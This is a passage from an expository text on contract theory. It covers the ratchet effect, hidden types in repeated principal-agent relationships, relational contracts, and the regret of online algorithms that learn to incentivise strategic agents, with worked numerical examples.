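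### When only the agent knows his type

The agent's type is a lasting private characteristic, such as k. Radner warns that his analysis does not work in general if the agent observes something at the start of the relationship that continues to affect payoffs.

A principal who doesn't know the agent's type can offer a choice of terms. Suppose k is either 1 or 2, and she offers a wage of 0.36 for an effort of 5/6 or a wage of 0.20 for an effort of 0.56. She intends the easier job for an agent with k = 2, but an agent with k = 1 also takes it, because he gets 0.291 from it and only 0.253 from the harder job.

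To get the agent to choose the harder job, the principal must raise that job's wage to about 0.407, which reduces her payoff from employing him from 0.473 to 0.426. Economists call the agent's extra gain an information rent because he gets it only by knowing something she doesn't. The penalty phase must also be long enough to stop an agent with k = 2 from taking the higher wage and idling.

If the principal can commit to the higher wage, the menu solves her problem. If she cannot, she learns from the agent's choice that k is 1 and can cut the wage back to 0.36 at the next review. A patient agent who expects this will take the easier job from the start.

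### The ratchet effect

This reluctance to look productive is called the ratchet effect. It arises because good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole (1988) show in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* how hard it is to avoid.

In their model, a regulator needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project costs β − e, where β is the firm's underlying cost and e is the manager's effort. Only the manager knows β. The regulator sees the project's cost, reimburses it and pays the manager something extra. The cost has no random component, so if she knew β, she could work out his effort exactly. She can't commit in the first period to what she will pay in the second, and the manager is free to quit.

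Suppose effort e costs the manager e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. A regulator who has learned β will demand a cost of β − 1 in the second period and pay the manager 0.5, which just covers his cost of effort. A manager who reveals his type therefore gains nothing from the second period.

Now suppose the first contract lets the manager keep every dollar he saves, and he imitates a firm whose underlying cost is 0.1 higher than his own. To match its costs, he reduces his effort from 1 to 0.9. This lowers his first-period payoff by only 0.005, because an effort of 1 was optimal and small changes around the optimum have little effect on his payoff. In the second period, the regulator sets terms for the less efficient firm. He can meet them with an effort of 0.9, for a gain of 0.095. Discounted at δ = 0.9, that gain is worth 0.086 in the first period, about 17 times his first-period loss. If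 the imitated firm's cost is only 0.05 higher, the ratio is about 35.

The regulator could pay a bonus for low costs in the first period. The bonus has to exceed 0.08 to stop the imitation, but any bonus above 0.005 attracts the less efficient manager, who can work unusually hard once, collect the money and quit before the terms get tougher. He loses nothing by quitting because he would have gained nothing from the second period.

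The only way to separate these two managers is to set their cost targets so far apart that neither wants to imitate the other. In this example the targets must differ by at least 0.855, although the firms' underlying costs differ by only 0.1. Eleven types spaced evenly over a range of 1 would need targets spanning at least 8.55. Laffont and Tirole prove that if β can take any value in an interval, no first-period scheme gets every type to reveal itself.

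Different types therefore often behave alike, which economists call pooling. When the regulator is only slightly unsure about β, her best option is to set almost every firm the same cost target, unless she uses a very complicated scheme in which widely different types still choose the same cost. Under a single target, the most efficient managers make little effort, and the least efficient may work harder than in the first best.

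A regulator who could commit would avoid this problem by offering the best one-period scheme twice and ignoring what she learned from the first period. Commitment serves the opposite purpose in Rogerson's contract, where it allows the principal to reward past results later.

Laffont and Tirole think such commitment is often unrealistic. A government can't bind its successors, and an employer can't foresee every new task or machine. They mention Levi's garment workers who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

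A patient agent is easier to motivate in Radner's game because he cares more about the penalty, but here he has more to gain from hiding his type. The agent with k = 1/2 gets at least 0.426 per period as long as the principal believes k is 1, and 0.25 once she knows the truth and offers the best one-period scheme. To keep his type hidden, he has to fail sometimes, even though he could succeed in every period.

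In an endless relationship, the agent might threaten to stop cooperating if the principal used information about his type against him. But James Malcomson showed in 2016 that even with this threat, types can't fully separate in a self-enforcing relationship if the players go on to cooperate efficiently after the agent has revealed his type.

### When neither side knows how hard the job is

The ratchet effect can arise even when the agent initially knows no more than the principal. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2016) studies a job that may be easy or hard. Both sides begin with the same beliefs about its difficulty and learn from the results, but only the agent knows whether he worked. If he shirks, the results are worse than if he had worked, and the principal, who thinks he did, becomes too pessimistic about the job.

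A simple case shows how the agent gains from this. Suppose the probability of success is 0.2, plus 0.3 if he works and another 0.3 if the job is easy. Working lowers his utility by 0.3, and at first both sides think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. In each period, the principal offers a one-period contract that makes him work and leaves him no better off than his outside option. If they deal only once, the contract must make success worth 1 unit of utility more to him than failure.

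If an agent shirks in the first of two periods, he knows it and the principal doesn't, so they judge the job differently afterwards. After a failure, the principal thinks the job has a 29% chance of being easy, while the agent thinks the chance is 38%. After a success, she puts the chance at 62% and he puts it at 71%. In both cases, she offers terms generous enough for someone with her more pessimistic view, so he expects to gain about 0.03 from them. To stop him from shirking, she must raise the first-period reward for success by about 0.1.

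| Periods in the relationship | Reward for success in the first period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.89 |
| 30 | 3.87 |

In this example, the reward rises by the same amount for every added period because two effects cancel out exactly. Both sides learn more about the job over time, so their beliefs move closer together, which tends to shrink the increases. But later contracts must also offer stronger rewards to prevent shirking, which makes each remaining difference in beliefs more valuable.

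Bhaskar and Mailath prove that, under a condition on the signals, the cost of inducing effort grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. They find a similar pattern in infinitely long relationships with discounting. Stronger rewards expose a risk-averse agent to more risk, so a principal in a very long relationship shouldn't try to make him work in every period. They show this for an agent with logarithmic utility, and for a series of principals who each employ the agent briefly.

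The result depends on uncertainty about the job rather than about the worker. If performance revealed the worker's talent, doing well would make other employers value him more, so he would work hard to look able, as the agent does in Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of careers. Laffont and Tirole's agent may instead try to look less able.

Learning about difficulty can also make pay rise and fall. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a principal offers an agent a share of the reward for solving a problem. She may raise his share to keep him searching after he becomes pessimistic, even though expecting a larger share later gives him a reason to search less now.

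### A promise for every possible type

Even a principal who can commit needs a more complicated contract when the agent's private type persists. A single promised utility is not enough, because an agent who had pretended to be another type would value the rest of the contract differently from an agent who really is that type.

Suppose the principal has promised an agent with k = 1 a payoff of 0.253 per period. Either arrangement in the table below provides that payoff.

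| Wage | Effort | Worth to an agent with k = 1 | Worth to an imitator with k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.833 | 0.253 | 0.426 |
| 0.20 | 0.624 | 0.253 | 0.350 |

The arrangements differ in how much they tempt an agent with k = 1/2 to pass himself off as the other type. A principal who wants to discourage this may prefer the arrangement with lower effort, even though it is less efficient. Her choice affects what the agent does now, so she must commit to it in advance.

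In 2000, Ana Fernandes and Christopher Phelan showed how to include a persistent private type in the recursive method. Besides the value promised to an agent who has been truthful and obedient, the contract specifies the continuation value for one who has deviated. The principal then faces a threat-keeping constraint as well as the promise-keeping constraint. The threat-keeping constraint requires today's terms and tomorrow's values together to give a deviator exactly the value specified for him. The same method covers effort with lasting effects.

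A contract with a separate promise for every possible private state quickly becomes hard to compute. The threat-keeping constraint also changes what the principal wants in later periods, because she may have to carry out an inefficient plan meant only to deter a lie the agent never told.

### When the principal has something to hide

An agent who works for a promised bonus also needs to know the principal's type. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, considers a principal who alone knows whether her outside option is high or low. As in Levin's model, courts can't enforce the bonus.

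The earlier example with hidden effort and cash payments shows how the principal might deceive the agent. Let δ = 0.85. At the efficient effort, the two players earn a combined 0.417 per period after the cost of effort. If they could earn a combined 0.20 apart, she can credibly promise the efficient bonus of 1 for each success. If they could earn 0.25 apart, staying together gains them at most 0.167 per period, and she can credibly promise at most about 0.93. But if the true figure is 0.25 and the agent believes it is 0.20, she can promise him 1, get the efficient effort and then refuse to pay. She saves 1 and gives up future gains worth only about 0.94 (0.167 × 0.85/0.15).

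A principal with a good outside option therefore wants to look committed. Halac shows that she can't prove her commitment by offering stronger incentives, because any offer that a committed principal would make appeals even more to one who plans to break her word. In the best contracts, either both types offer weak incentives that even the less committed one will honour, or both offer strong incentives until the less committed one defaults. Strong incentives are worthwhile only if the agent thinks default sufficiently unlikely. Under them, he may grow more confident and work harder with every bonus he receives, even as the risk of a default and a breakup rises.

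If the agent makes the offers, a principal with a poor outside option is instead tempted to pretend she has a good one, so that the agent will settle for less. The agent often can't get her to reveal the truth, because she gains more from holding out for better terms in future than she loses by rejecting his offer today.

These results depend on Halac's assumption that a broken promise may end the relationship, but that rejecting an offer or making an unexpected one does not. If the players could treat hard bargaining like a broken promise, many other outcomes would be possible.

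### Learning the agent's preferences from his choices

The principal can try out different terms and see how the agent responds, instead of asking him about his type. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have studied how quickly she can learn this way. They measure her success by regret, which is how much less she earns in total than a principal who knew the agent's preferences from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, her average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

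Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, start with a case in which the principal sees the agent's actions but not how much he likes them. For example, a health service might pay patients to take statins without knowing how much the side effects bother them. In each round, the principal sets a payment for every possible action, and the agent chooses the action whose payment and private reward add up to the most.

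The principal can narrow down the agent's private rewards by observing his choices. If a patient skips his pills when offered 3 for taking them, then skipping them is worth at least 3 more to him than taking them. If he takes them when offered 5, skipping is worth at most 5 more. The principal can learn only such differences, because adding the same amount to every private reward would leave all the agent's choices unchanged.

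The principal's algorithm offers random payments in some rounds to learn. In the others, it picks the action that seems most profitable and offers the estimated minimum payment needed to get the agent to choose it, plus a safety margin. Dogan and colleagues state that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(T log T).

Their algorithm, as printed, doesn't seem to achieve this. It makes random offers with probability m/t in round t, so with m = 4 it would make only about 54 in a million rounds. Because the safety margin depends on the number of random offers, it would shrink too slowly. However, in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2025) list an algorithm by Scheid and colleagues that reaches the same rate for this type of agent. They also explain why no algorithm can do better than order √T.

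This agent knows his own rewards perfectly. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, drop that assumption and let him experiment, as long as he chooses wrongly less and less often. The principal then has to learn from someone who is still making mistakes. Liu and Ratliff reduce the regret for this case from order T^(11/12) to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. They also study an agent who experiments and acts on his average results so far, which may be misleading. For this second agent, they obtain a regret rate of T^(2/3).

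Learning is harder when effort is hidden, because the principal sees only outcomes that depend partly on luck. Suppose she can choose any payment within set limits for each of m possible outcomes. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that the best achievable regret is then of order T^(m/(m+1)). A small change in pay can make the agent switch to a different action, and each extra outcome gives the principal more combinations of payments to test. If she instead pays him a fixed share of the reward, the best rate is T^(2/3), according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026).

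| Problem | Order of regret | Size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible actions, agent knows his rewards | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Visible actions, agent learns and experiments | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hidden actions, two outcomes | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hidden actions, five outcomes | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |

The last column omits constants and logarithms, so its values are useful only for comparing the problems. The bottom row's average loss of 0.1 per round after a million rounds would be large in the running example.

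The principal also needs some regularity in the agents' behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) studies agents of different types who arrive one after another. If the principal doesn't know in advance how each type responds to payments, any algorithm can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, even with only two types and three actions.

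*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies the problem closest to an unknown k. The agent's private type is its cost per unit of effort, and the principal sees only outcomes. The algorithm estimates the type by a binary search that allows for luck in the outcomes, then settles on a contract with enough slack to work even if the estimate is slightly off.

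### Why a far-sighted agent may mislead the principal

Nearly all these algorithms assume that the agent does what is best for him in the current round. In the running example, such an agent would quickly reveal his type. If the principal offered 1/3 for each success over 100 periods, an agent with k = 2 would succeed about 29 times, one with k = 1 about 58 times, and one with k = 1/2 every time.

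But suppose the agent with k = 1/2 knows that the principal will use these results to set her later terms. He can work at 0.577 instead of full effort, so that his results look like those of an agent with k = 1. This lowers his payoff from 0.327 to 0.25 per period, a total loss of about 7.7 over the trial. Afterwards he gets 0.426 per period under the review strategy instead of 0.25, so a very patient agent recovers the loss in 44 periods. More data wouldn't expose him, because he can keep working at 0.577 for as long as she collects it.

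Dogan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their model and give an example with three actions.

| Action | Principal's reward | Agent's true reward | Reward the agent pretends to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9.5 |

An honest agent chooses action 2 without any payment, so the principal gets 8 and he gets 4. If he consistently behaves as though action 3 were worth 9.5 to him, she has to pay him 5.5 to choose action 2, which leaves her with 2.5 and him with 9.5. He can't exaggerate much further, because above 10 she would do better to let him take action 3.

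Dogan and colleagues point out that an agent can gain the most from pretending to have different rewards only if he knows the principal's own rewards and how she sets her payments, and they think few agents know this much. Their regret guarantee still holds when the agent pretends, but it compares the principal with someone who knows the pretended rewards, so she can have low regret without having learned the agent's true rewards.

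In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Deng and Li (2026) ask how much such an agent could take. In their model, the principal infers the agent's costs from his past behaviour and doesn't suspect manipulation. Suppose a job is worth 1 to her and costs him 0.25. If he behaves as though it cost him 1, she thinks she must pay him 1. She is then indifferent between hiring him and not, and if she hires him, he gets the whole surplus of 0.75. Deng and Li prove that an agent can always do this when the principal can't verify his costs.

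If the principal can verify the costs the agent reports, he can no longer invent a cost, but he can conceal his better methods or waste effort. This still guarantees him at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus, and her share can be arbitrarily small. These results assume an unusually trusting principal. A more suspicious one might refuse to pay so much, or test the agent in ways he had not prepared for.

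*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) deals directly with an agent who plans ahead. The principal waits before acting on what she learns, so any benefit from misleading her arrives later. If the agent discounts the future, a long enough delay makes deception hardly worthwhile. He then behaves almost as though he cared only about the current round, and her regret grows roughly as √T. She doesn't see his actions, but he reports a type to her in every round, which gives her extra information.

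Their agent's type is drawn afresh each round, so the result doesn't cover a lasting characteristic such as k. But the running example shows how the delay would have to depend on the agent's patience. Suppose that after the 100-period trial the principal offers the same temporary terms, whatever the trial's outcome, before setting her final ones. The table shows how long the temporary terms must last for an agent with k = 1/2 to gain nothing by imitating one with k = 1.

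| Agent's δ | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28 periods |
| 0.999 | about 3,100 periods |
| 0.99975 | about 18,000 periods |

Wu and colleagues assume that the principal is more patient than the agent, so waiting hurts her less. But when k is 1, a 900-period review works only if the agent's δ is at least about 0.99975. If each period is a day, a principal facing an agent that patient would have to wait about 49 years before using what she had learned.
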